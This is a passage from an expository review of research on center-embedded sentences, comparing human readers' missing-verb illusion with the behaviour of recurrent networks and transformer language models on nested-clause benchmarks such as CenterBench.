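In "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" and "The water that the customer that the waiter disliked drank was cold", each relative clause describes the object of its own verb. Karlsson found no examples of this pattern, but most of the depth-two sentences in experiments have it. People and networks have probably encountered few such sentences before an experiment.

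Karlsson takes these figures as evidence that unlimited nesting isn't central to language in use, and traces deeper center embedding to a written style that began with authors such as Aristotle and Cicero. The figures don't establish what English grammar allows, since people can understand some sentences they would almost never say. *An interference account of the missing-VP effect* gives an example from the psychologist Thomas Bever: "The reporter who everyone that I met trusts said the president won't resign yet." This sentence has depth two but is fairly easy to understand, and its innermost subject is the pronoun "I". Lakretz, Dehaene and King's English LSTM also made fewer errors when the inner subject was a pronoun.

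### The missing verb

One experiment used this sentence of depth two: "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice." The peasant carried the craftsman, the craftsman hurt the carpenter, and the carpenter supervised the apprentice. Without "hurt", the sentence is ungrammatical because it has three subjects but only two verbs, yet many English readers don't notice. Lyn Frazier described this illusion in 1985 and credited Janet Fodor with the observation.

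In 1999, Edward Gibson and James Thomas asked people to rate center-embedded sentences with three verbs. People rated ungrammatical versions that lacked the middle verb no worse than complete ones. Morten Christiansen and Maryellen MacDonald later found that people rated the ungrammatical versions higher, even when both versions were equally long.

The illusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers keep a stack. After "carried" and "supervised", a stack would still hold the carpenter, so the reader would know that its verb was missing. Even keeping count of the subjects that still lacked verbs would be enough to detect the error.

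Gibson and Thomas proposed that readers forget one of the verbs they are expecting. Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2009), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, explain how the proposal works. Each expectation has a cost, equal to the number of new people or things mentioned since it arose. A relative clause creates two expectations, one for its verb and one for the gap where its object would normally be. These are the costs once the reader has reached "the peasant":

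| Expected verb | Mentioned since the expectation arose | Cost of the verb | Cost of the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter's verb ("supervised") | – | 0, by assumption | – | 0 |
| craftsman's verb ("hurt") | craftsman, peasant | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| peasant's verb ("carried") | peasant | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total of 6 is more than the reader can hold, so the reader forgets the expectation that takes the most memory, the one for "hurt". Nothing in how a full stack works would make it lose the middle item. Lakretz and colleagues' LSTMs also did worst on the middle verbs of deeply nested sentences.

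If readers have forgotten the middle verb, the complete sentence should be the harder one, because it has one more verb than they expect. They should slow down at the last verb or just after it. Vasishth and colleagues tested this by measuring reading times with self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see each word, and eye-tracking, in which a camera records where they look and for how long. Most of the experiments had 16 target sentences hidden among about 60 others.

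German allows a further test because the verb comes last in its subordinate clauses, so German speakers often have to wait for a verb. In *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses*, Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016) added Dutch, which also puts these verbs last, and tested German and Dutch speakers on English sentences.

| Study | Readers | Sentences | Method | Easier version |
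|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasishth and colleagues | 49 English speakers | English | self-paced | middle verb missing |
| Vasishth and colleagues | 47 English speakers | English | eye-tracking | middle verb missing |
| Vasishth and colleagues | 50 English speakers | English with commas | self-paced | middle verb missing |
| Vasishth and colleagues | 39 German speakers | German | self-paced | complete |
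| Vasishth and colleagues | 51 German speakers | German | eye-tracking | complete |
| Frank and colleagues | 24 Dutch speakers | Dutch | self-paced | complete |
| Frank and colleagues | 39 German speakers | English | self-paced | middle verb missing |
| Frank and colleagues | 22 Dutch speakers | English | self-paced | middle verb missing |

English speakers did not understand the complete sentences well. In the first experiment, they correctly answered 58% of yes-or-no questions about these sentences, compared with 66% for sentences missing the middle verb. Vasishth and colleagues wrote the questions only to keep people reading for meaning and drew no conclusions from the scores.

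German requires commas around relative clauses, so German readers might notice that a verb is missing by counting commas. Adding commas to the English sentences didn't remove the illusion, though English readers have less practice using commas as a cue. The Dutch result is better evidence against the comma explanation, because Dutch doesn't require these commas and its readers still found the complete version easier.

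### Memory or experience?

Vasishth and colleagues suggested that speakers of German become better at remembering which verbs are still to come. Better memory should also help in a second language, but German and Dutch speakers had the illusion in English. Dutch speakers took about 27% longer to read the word after the last verb when the English sentence was complete than when a verb was missing, and German speakers took about 8% longer. The Dutch group were students of English and averaged 28 out of 30 on an English test, while the German group averaged 20. Frank and colleagues infer that the illusion grows with experience of English, in which three verbs in a row are rare.

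The evidence for this has some gaps. The comparison between the two groups was not planned in advance, and the groups differed in more than their English. Reading more complete depth-two sentences during the experiment also didn't weaken the illusion, though an account based on experience might predict that it would. Frank and colleagues suspect readers would need to see far more of them.

The Dutch sentences also had a different structure from the English ones. The English sentences were like "The mother who the daughter who the sister found frightened greeted the grandmother." The Dutch ones were equivalent to "The mother who frightened the daughter who found the sister greeted the grandmother", but with all the verbs at the end. Relative clauses of the Dutch kind are more common and easier to understand. Frank and colleagues reply that readers have to hold the same number of nouns in memory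 in both languages, and that the Dutch sentences contained extra adverbs, which should have made them harder. But the Dutch effect was modest, with reading at most about 13% slower when the verb was missing, and the 95% credible interval for that estimate just included zero.

### Recurrent networks with human-like errors

Recurrent networks offer another way to separate the effects of experience from those of memory, because researchers can control what a network is trained on. In 1999 Christiansen and Chater trained simple recurrent networks on small artificial languages with nested or crossing dependencies. In 2015 they wrote that the networks were biased toward links between nearby words even before training, and needed training on center-embedded sentences to overcome this bias.

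Christiansen and MacDonald built on this work to simulate a finding by Emmon Bach and colleagues. People rated German sentences with nested verbs and Dutch sentences with crossing verbs as equally hard at depth one, but the German ones were harder at depth two. The networks showed the same pattern in how far their predictions departed from the words the grammar allowed next. They had no separate stack and no memory limit added by hand.

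The match doesn't rule out a stack in people, because a stack-based model can make the same prediction. *A Processing Model for Free Word Order Languages* uses an automaton with an extended stack. In Dutch sentences, the automaton can start removing clauses at the first verb, but in German it has to keep them all until the last verb. A theory that measures difficulty by how much the stack holds, and for how long, therefore also predicts that German is harder.

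The missing verb is more informative, because a stack wouldn't miss it. Felix Engelmann and Vasishth trained simple recurrent networks on miniature languages in 2009, and the illusion was stronger in networks whose language put verbs early than in those whose language put them last. Frank then trained a single network on more than 10 million Dutch and English sentences from real text. It could read the sentences that people had read, so Frank and colleagues could compare its surprisal at the word after the last verb:

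| Language | Complete sentence | Middle verb missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 3.49 | 4.40 |
| English | 2.46 | 2.15 |

Leaving out the verb made the next word harder for the network to predict in Dutch and easier in English. People show the same reversal, but the fit isn't exact. Frank and colleagues think the human delay at this word in English began at the last verb, where the network's difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.08).

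The network had the same number of units for each language, so the reversal must come from differences between the languages in the training text or the test sentences. This supports the experience-based account. Memory limits may still matter, because a reader with an exact record of three unfinished clauses would expect three verbs even if such sentences were very rare. Experience seems to determine which errors a reader with limited memory makes.

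### Finding a noun by its description

Many psychologists now doubt that readers keep a stack. In cue-based retrieval, a verb triggers a memory search for a noun that fits it. Lewis and Vasishth published an influential version of this theory in 2005. Their model uses grammatical and semantic cues at the same time by default, according to Mertzen's dissertation on sentence processing.

In "The diamond that the thief stole glittered", the verb "glittered" needs a subject that can shine. "The diamond" fits that description and "the thief" does not, so the reader retrieves "the diamond" from memory. A stack would return "the diamond" because of its position, whatever the noun meant. Retrieval by description can fail because memories of nouns fade as more words arrive and similar nouns compete. "The mother who the daughter who the sister found" is a hard opening partly because all three nouns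 fit almost any verb that might follow.

This account makes the diamond test harder to interpret. A reader who retrieves nouns by meaning could understand all 40 of Wilcox and colleagues' original items without storing the order of the nouns, because the meanings determine which noun goes with which verb. If people read these sentences that way, a network that does the same is behaving like a person but not like a stack. Evidence that readers store the order would have to come from sentences in which every noun suits every verb, and people find those sentences hardest.

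### Predicting from an imperfect memory

Richard Futrell, Edward Gibson and Roger Levy proposed a different account in 2020, which they call lossy-context surprisal. Ordinary surprisal assumes that a reader predicts the next word from an exact record of the earlier words. Under the new theory, the reader predicts from a damaged record. In a 2023 talk, Futrell (2023) wrote the result as a sum:

S(word | memory) = S(word | context) + memory cost

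Hahn and colleagues turned this into a working model and used it to study nested sentences. Their model keeps some of the last 20 words and replaces the others with blanks. The chance of keeping a word depends on the word and how long ago it appeared. They tuned these chances so that the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as possible while keeping a fixed average number of words. The tuned model tended to keep recent words and rare words, and to lose common ones like "that" and "who".

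The model then considers every context that fits what is left:

S(word | memory) = −log₂ Σ P(word | context) × P(context | memory)

A reader with imperfect memory predicts the next word by summing over the possible contexts, weighted by their probability. Suppose someone has read "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient" and the next word is "was". If they remembered the context exactly, "was" might have a probability of 1/4, a surprisal of 2 bits. Now suppose they have forgotten "that". "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient" is a more likely English sentence, and "was" can't follow it. If the reader gives the true context a probability of only 1/8, the probability of "was" falls to 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32, a surprisal of 5 bits. Forgetting "that" has added 3 bits.

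The verb that closes the outer clause should be easier to read when the outer noun is "fact" than when it is "report", although both sentences have the same structure. In English text, "that" follows "the fact" about 70% of the time and "the report" about 0.7% of the time, so a reader who has forgotten "that" after "the fact" can easily restore it. If the true context then has a probability of 1/2, "was" has a surprisal of 3 bits.

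Hahn and colleagues tested 100 English speakers with the maze task, in which people build a sentence by choosing between the correct next word and a wrong one. The Gulordava LSTM helped generate the wrong words. The last verb took 217 milliseconds longer at depth two than at depth one. In the nested sentences, people were 166 milliseconds faster after nouns like "fact" than after nouns like "report". With no embedded clause, as in "The fact was surprising", "fact" slowed people by 297 milliseconds at the verb, because they expected "that".

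A second experiment with 200 people had similar results and also varied the inner verb. People took 96 milliseconds longer to read the final verb after "annoyed the patient" than after "cured the patient". A report can annoy a patient but can't cure one, so "cured" makes the mistaken context less plausible. In a third experiment, people completed openings such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat". In English, Spanish and German, they left out a verb more often after nouns like "report".

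A stack of limited size would explain why depth two is harder than depth one, but not why "fact" helps. The theory also explains the missing verb, because a reader who forgets a word like "who" and reconstructs a sentence with one clause fewer needs only two verbs. Readers of German often see several nouns before their verbs, so they are more likely to reconstruct the true context. *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026) calls this the best current explanation of the missing-verb illusion.

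The model's predictions match the human pattern only if it is set to keep between roughly 4 and 17 of the last 20 words on average. Hahn and colleagues took the probability of the next word in each possible context from GPT-2, so the model relies on whatever means a transformer uses to detect that "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient" still needs a verb. The theory replaces the stack as a description of what readers remember, but it doesn't explain how they use the remembered words to determine that a verb is needed. Hahn and colleagues present it as a theory of what readers compute, compatible with retrieval by cues as the mechanism.

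### Returning to the outer clause

In *Center-Embedding and Constituency in the Brain* (2022), Mitropolsky, Ejaz and colleagues built a parser from simulated neurons that handles center embedding without a stack. They rejected a stack because they saw no biologically plausible way to build one. In their parser, groups of neurons that fire together represent words, and connections between the groups record which word depends on which.

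Their parser instead keeps the words of the sentence, in order, in a working memory. For "dogs, when they run, chase cats", it works as follows:

1. It reads "dogs" and makes it the subject of the outer clause.
2. At the first comma, it clears its current state and reads "when they run" as a new sentence.
3. At the second comma, it clears its state again, goes back to "dogs" and reactivates the word briefly.
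4. It skips the inner clause, which it has already analyzed, and reads "chase cats" as the rest of the outer clause.

The parser returns to a word quickly, with the neurons firing only once, compared with at least 20 times when it first analyzes the word. It correctly analyzed all 20 test sentences, which had embedding depths of zero to two.

Mitropolsky and colleagues then proved that finite-state devices that can mark places in their input and return to the latest mark recognize exactly the context-free languages, the same class that devices with a stack recognize. So even conclusive evidence against a stack in the brain wouldn't show that people lack a general method for nesting.

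The parser can in principle handle any depth of embedding, so as a theory of human reading it needs some further limit to explain the missing-verb illusion. It also needs a clear signal, such as a comma or a pause, wherever a clause begins or ends. A standard recurrent network can't use this method because it keeps no list of earlier words to return to.

### Human reaction times on the benchmark's sentences

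The illusion involves sentences of depth two, but most tests of networks use depth one. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (Wilcox, Vani and Levy, 2021) collected reaction times on 16 test suites adapted from Hu and colleagues' benchmark. It left out the two center-embedding suites, so its data don't measure how much "glittered stole" slows readers down. The closest suite it included tests agreement across a relative clause, with sentences like "The lawyers that the mayor hired are very organized."

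About thirty people read each item in a version of the maze task where some of the wrong choices were invented words, because at an ungrammatical point in a sentence neither of two real words would have been correct. The researchers compared the reaction times with surprisals from the Google LSTM, the Gulordava LSTM, GPT-2 and an RNNG.

For the Gulordava LSTM, each extra bit of surprisal was estimated to slow people down by 8.8 milliseconds, so the predicted delay for a word that was 10 bits more surprising in the ungrammatical version was 88 milliseconds. The human delays were much longer than predicted. Averaged over the 16 suites, they exceeded the predictions by 95 milliseconds for GPT-2, 107 for the RNNG, 117 for the Gulordava LSTM and 126 for the Google LSTM. For the predictions to match the human delays, either the delay per bit or the surprisal of the ungrammatical words would have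 to be nearly ten times as large.

Apart from the size of the difference, people and models usually agreed on which version was harder. People were above chance on 13 of the 16 suites, meaning that they read the critical words faster in the grammatical version in more than half of the comparisons. One of the three exceptions was agreement across a relative clause like "that the mayor hired", where the noun inside the clause was always an attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject.

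Marvin and Linzen's participants did far better than an LSTM on the outer verb, but they could compare two whole sentences. It is fairer to compare a recurrent network with people who read one word at a time, as they did in this experiment and in Lakretz and colleagues' Italian one. Here, people did no better on the outer verb than an LSTM performing at chance.

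## How do larger language models cope with deeper nesting?

Most large language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each word they have read, so they don't have to fit a whole sentence into one hidden state. To predict the next word, a transformer compares the current position with every earlier word, gives each a weight, and adds up their vectors in proportion to those weights. It repeats this operation, called attention, in every layer. After "The diamond that the thief stole", a transformer can take information directly from "diamond", whereas an LSTM has only the information about "diamond" that its gates have preserved. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) attributes transformers' skill with nested agreement to this access to earlier input.

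A transformer could find the right noun for each verb without a stack if it labeled each noun with the number of nouns waiting for a verb at that point, including itself. In "The water that the customer that the waiter disliked drank was cold", the water is 1, the customer is 2 and the waiter is 3. After "disliked", the sentence has had three nouns and one verb, so two nouns are still waiting, and the next verb belongs to the latest noun labeled 2, the customer. This count is enough for a transformer because it can look back at the earlier nouns, whereas an LSTM also has to store the nouns in its state. *Understanding LLM Failures* notes that attention can handle nested brackets up to a fixed depth, given enough resources. Success on nested sentences is therefore weaker evidence of a compressed, stack-like state in a transformer than in an LSTM.

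### Three extra words

Having every earlier word available doesn't guarantee that a network will use the right one. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, gave English versions of the Italian nested sentences to four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. (The final paper appeared in 2022 as *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*)

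On short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are", the largest GPT-2 was almost perfect on both verbs and much better than the Gulordava LSTM. The smaller versions made more errors on the outer verb, but on no more than 20% of the sentences. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that attention may give transformers an advantage with hierarchical structure.

Adding a three-word phrase to the inner clause sharply reduced accuracy on the inner verb. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", the inner subject is singular and the nouns on either side of it are plural. All four models usually preferred "hold" to the correct "holds", so they did worse than chance. This happened in only one of the eight combinations of singular and plural nouns, and all four models stayed above chance on the outer verb.

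In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", the transformer probably hasn't lost the information it needs, since it can still consult "man". It seems to weigh the nouns wrongly. If it spread its attention over all three nouns, it would find two plurals and one singular, and so favor a plural verb. That can't be the whole explanation, because the transformers didn't fall below chance on the mirror image, "The key that the men near the cabinet hold", where most of the nouns are singular. The models also had a general bias toward plural verbs, and a majority vote combined with that bias would fit both results. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the bias arises because English adds an ending to the singular verb. Italian marks the plural, and their Italian LSTMs had the opposite bias.

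### A few examples in the prompt

The Italian readers had stayed slightly above chance on these inner verbs, which seemed to separate people from transformers. But the readers, unlike the transformers, had practiced and received feedback. To make the comparison fairer, Lampinen put a few correct sentences before each test sentence. The main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer that DeepMind introduced in 2022.

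Without examples, Chinchilla did worse than chance in two of the eight combinations. With two short examples, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy", it made fewer errors than the readers in every combination. With eight examples, its error rate was below 10% in every combination. Only one or two of these examples had the long nested structure, and their vocabulary didn't overlap with the test sentences. A version of the model with 7 billion parameters also outperformed the readers.

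Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, and two sentences are too few to teach a grammar, so Chinchilla must have acquired most of the ability in training. Lampinen suggests that the examples lead the model to imitate careful writing, whereas much of the internet text it learned from contains agreement errors. In support of this, Chinchilla still did much better than the readers when none of its eight examples was nested.

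Lampinen also reanalyzed the readers' answers. After practice, they were not clearly better than chance the first time they saw the hardest sentences. They may have improved later, but each of the 55 people who finished the experiment saw the hardest type only five times, and the trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). The comparison is also between Italian readers and English models, so it is better evidence that transformers can handle these sentences than that they outperform people.

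Putting two more plural phrases before the inner verb raised Chinchilla's error rate modestly, to less than 20%. Adding another plural noun at the start, which brings the sentence to depth two, raised it much more, although it stayed below the readers' rate at depth one. If Chinchilla had relied on the nearest nouns, the added phrases would have raised its error rate more than the added noun did. But both tests scored the innermost verb, so they don't establish whether Chinchilla could match the middle noun of a depth-two sentence with its verb.

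### CenterBench

In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025), Daniel Hardt asked models which noun performed which action in sentences nested one to four levels deep. Madhusudan and colleagues report that GPT-4, released in 2023, kept its accuracy up to depth three or four. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant report in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) that models that had seen examples were almost perfect in Hardt's study.

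Hardt didn't control for plausibility, so a model could have answered some questions by knowing that dogs chase cats. Madhusudan and colleagues built CenterBench to measure how much models depend on such knowledge. It has 360 sentences, 30 plausible and 30 implausible at each depth from one to six. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences from lists of common animals, occupations and vehicles. For the implausible ones, the researchers gave each noun a verb typical of a different noun, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." They checked every sentence by hand and corrected the faulty ones.

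CenterBench has six questions for every noun, 9,720 in total. The examples here are for "The dog that the mailman startled barked." The last column is an analysis of the questions and doesn't come from the benchmark.

| Question type | Example | Expected answer | What a model needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What did the dog do? | bark | match a noun with its verb |
| Agent | Who startled the dog? | the mailman | find the next noun after "dog" |
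| Count | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 | count the nouns |
| Nested dependency | What did the entity that was startled do? | barked | find the next verb after "startled" |
| Causal sequence | What series of events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog | assume that one event caused the other |
| Chain consequence | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked | assume that one event caused the other |

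The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (spring 2025). They also tested reasoning versions, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These were Claude and Gemini with a thinking mode turned on, and R1 (January 2025), a separate DeepSeek model. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

When the models answered without reasoning, accuracy over all question types fell from about 80% at depth one to between 24% and 52% at depth six, depending on the model and on whether the sentences were plausible. The decline was roughly linear for all three models. Plausibility made little difference at depths one and two, but from depth three the models did better on plausible sentences, and the gap grew with depth.

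### What the scores measure

The overall scores mix nesting with other difficulties. On plausible sentences at depth one, Claude without reasoning answered 99.2% of the action and agent questions correctly but only 44.5% of the two causal types, so one level of nesting was clearly not the obstacle. The causal questions have a flaw, because "The dog that the mailman startled barked" identifies which dog barked without stating that it barked because of the mailman. A careful reader could reasonably answer that no event led to the barking, and CenterBench would mark that answer wrong.

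The action and agent questions, which CenterBench classes as easy, give a clearer view of the effect of depth. These are Claude's scores on them:

| Depth | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
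| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

On plausible sentences, most of the decline in accuracy happened between depths one and two. On implausible sentences, accuracy fell by more than half. Without reasoning, Claude evidently used its knowledge of what dogs and mailmen do to make up for losing track of the structure.

The plausibility gap also depends on the question. Averaged over the three models and all depths, it was 27.6 points for action questions (78.8% against 51.2%), 15.1 for agent questions and 1.8 for nested-dependency questions. The small gap on nested-dependency questions makes sense if a model can answer them by finding the next verb, whatever it means. Action questions, which had the largest gap, require the model to pair nouns with verbs in reverse order, as a stack would. On chain-consequence questions,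 the models did slightly better on the implausible sentences (20.4% against 14.8%).

Madhusudan and colleagues report each model's median gap over the 36 combinations of depth and question type as 14.6 points for DeepSeek, 22.6 for Gemini and 26.8 for Claude. Claude's figure is hard to reconcile with its other results, because when the question types are paired by difficulty, its gap exceeds 26.8 points in only three of the 18 combinations, the easy questions at depths four to six. The average gap over all three models and all questions was only a little over nine points at depth six.

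Two features of the design probably inflate the gap. The plausible and implausible sentences have the same structure but different words, so some of the difference could come from unfamiliar vocabulary in the implausible ones, such as "trumpeted at" and "neighed at". The researchers also corrected the automatic scoring by hand only for the plausible half. They found errors in 1.05% of the scores, mostly on action questions, where the program had rejected correct but incomplete answers. If the implausible half had the same error rate, the missing corrections could account for at most about six of the 27.6 points on action questions.

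Reasoning nearly closed Claude's gap on the easy questions and raised its score on the causal questions at depth six from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

A model that writes out its steps can list the nouns, pair them with verbs and cross them off, using the text as extra memory. Miller and Chomsky's distinction between knowing a grammar and having the memory to use it applies here. The improvement with reasoning suggests that Claude had the knowledge it needed, but it is little evidence of what the network's internal state can hold.

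Reasoning didn't always help. At depth one, it lowered Claude's accuracy on the counting and nested-dependency questions about implausible sentences from 95.0% to 82.5%. Claude and DeepSeek sometimes counted four nouns correctly and then doubted the answer. In one sentence, grammatically, a teacher read a mailman his rights, but Gemini answered that nobody did. DeepSeek identified the teacher after 3,498 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Claude did so after 601.

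### Human readers and newer models

In CenterBench's pilot test, 24 people each read one sentence and answered six questions about one of its nouns, with three people per sentence. Accuracy on plausible sentences was 83% at depth one, 67% at depth two, 39% at depth three and 72% at depth four. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that plausibility has unpredictable effects on people, unlike its effects on models.

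The pilot is too small to support that conclusion. Each percentage comes from 18 answers about a single sentence, so the rise from 39% to 72% is a rise from 7 correct answers to 13. Different people gave those answers, about different sentences. One unusually clear sentence or one careful reader could have caused the rise.

Amouyal and colleagues collected far more human data at depth two, with 40 sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." Ten people answered a question about each one. They saw each word for less than half a second and then had five seconds to answer. Only 32.3% of their answers were correct. The researchers gave the same questions to 31 models. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) scored 90%, and both o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 98%, even at their lowest reasoning setting.

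These scores far exceed the human one, but the questions cover only the innermost clause. The answer to "Who did the student like?" lies in five consecutive words, "teacher that the student liked", so a model could answer it without working out who called or who sat. This also makes the low human score more surprising, though the fast presentation probably contributed to it.

GPT-5 appears to be the newest model with published results on center-embedded sentences, so the limits of models from 2026 are unknown. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests a related skill, deduction at increasing depth, using questions with two possible answers. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a depth of 16 and declined at depths of 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to a depth of 12 and was near chance at 22. Accuracy fell with depth for every model,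 but the best ones failed only at depths far beyond those in CenterBench. However, a series of deductions needn't be nested the way clauses are, and newer models have already replaced these two.

### Inside the transformers

A transformer could answer questions badly even if it represented the structure well, so researchers have also looked for that structure in its vectors. A structural probe is a small trained function used to recover a sentence's grammatical tree. It transforms the vectors so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of grammatical links between them. In "The mouse that the cat chases moves", four words separate "mouse" from "moves", but the two are only one link apart. Researchers then rebuild the tree by joining the closest words.

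*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* applies two such probes to Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, both from 2023, and to the older BERT-large. On center-embedded sentences, the probes detected the link between a subject and its verb more often when the pair was more deeply nested. Word distance explains this, because the innermost pair is also the closest together. In right-branching sentences, whose pairs are all equally close, accuracy fell with depth, though it recovered somewhat for the last pair. Putting a few adverbs between a subject and its verb also greatly lowered accuracy.

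The probes may be more sensitive to distance than the models are. The probes learned from ordinary text, where most linked words are neighbors, and they can find only structure that a linear transformation reveals. The researchers mention both possibilities, along with a third, that the models don't fully represent the structure. So these results can't show whether a transformer keeps a reliable record of deeply nested clauses.

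Other probes suggest that a model's ability to recognize grammatical sentences depends little on meaning. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and their average accuracy fell by only 1.06 points when the test sentences were implausible. CenterBench's much larger gap could therefore arise when a model uses its grammatical knowledge to answer questions. But recognizing that a sentence is grammatical is easier than pairing seven nouns with seven verbs, so the pairing itself could also depend on meaning.

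In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Wang found that GPT-2 and Gemma 2 distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical center-embedded sentences by surprisal, but did not reproduce native speakers' clear-cut judgments. This may reflect the measure more than the models' grasp of grammar, because surprisal is continuous and also depends on how common the words are.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters represent nested and unnested sentences. The sentences in each pair use the same words in a different order. For example, the center-embedded "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is paired with the right-branching "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The paper estimates the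 intrinsic dimension of each layer's representations, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. A higher number suggests that the layer is doing more complex processing.

The center-embedded sentences had a higher intrinsic dimension than the right-branching ones in the earlier layers. The difference disappeared in the middle layers and then reversed in four of the six models. The researchers link the early difference to matching the distant subject with its verb. They suggest the reversal occurs because they measured the last word, which is inside the relative clause only in the right-branching sentences.

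Both kinds of sentence have one relative clause, so the comparison shows the effect of the clause's position, not of nesting depth. Removing one layer at a time changed the models' next-word predictions about as much for one kind as for the other. The early layers may do extra processing on center-embedded sentences, but none was especially important for those sentences.

### Center-embedded sentences in training

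If nested sentences are hard for a model because they are rare, adding them to the training text should help. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* by training small transformers from scratch on artificial English with a 72-word vocabulary. One task was the question task that DuSell and Cotterell also used. In this task, only new sentences, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", show whether a network has learned to move the main auxiliary verb or just the first one.

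The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged. Qin and colleagues varied these statements and trained 50 networks on each mixture. None of the networks learned the correct rule when they had no statements to copy, or only right-branching ones. When the statements were all center-embedded, the networks strongly favored the correct rule, although they had never seen a center-embedded statement turned into a question.

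Center-embedded sentences probably have this effect because the simpler strategy of predicting each verb from a nearby noun, which works in right-branching sentences, leads to errors. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", the noun nearest to "are" is "cabinet", so a network has to connect the verb to "keys" to predict it correctly.

In a second task, the networks changed past-tense verbs to the present and had to make them agree with their subjects. When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on new right-branching sentences and about at chance on new center-embedded ones. As the share rose to 50%, most succeeded on both.

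Mixed training text also made results on the question task less predictable. Some networks settled on the correct rule, others on the simpler one, and many switched between the two during training. All of them were perfect on sentences like those in training, so the difference appeared only on the new sentences.

Qin and colleagues' center-embedded sentences have a single relative clause, often without its own subject, so a network has to remember one noun until its verb. Their experiments show how a network might learn that a verb belongs to its own clause's subject, but they don't test whether more center-embedded training text would help a model at depth two or beyond. Lakretz and colleagues trained LSTMs on deeply nested sentences, but the LSTMs still failed on sentences deeper than those in training, which suggests that such training has a limit.
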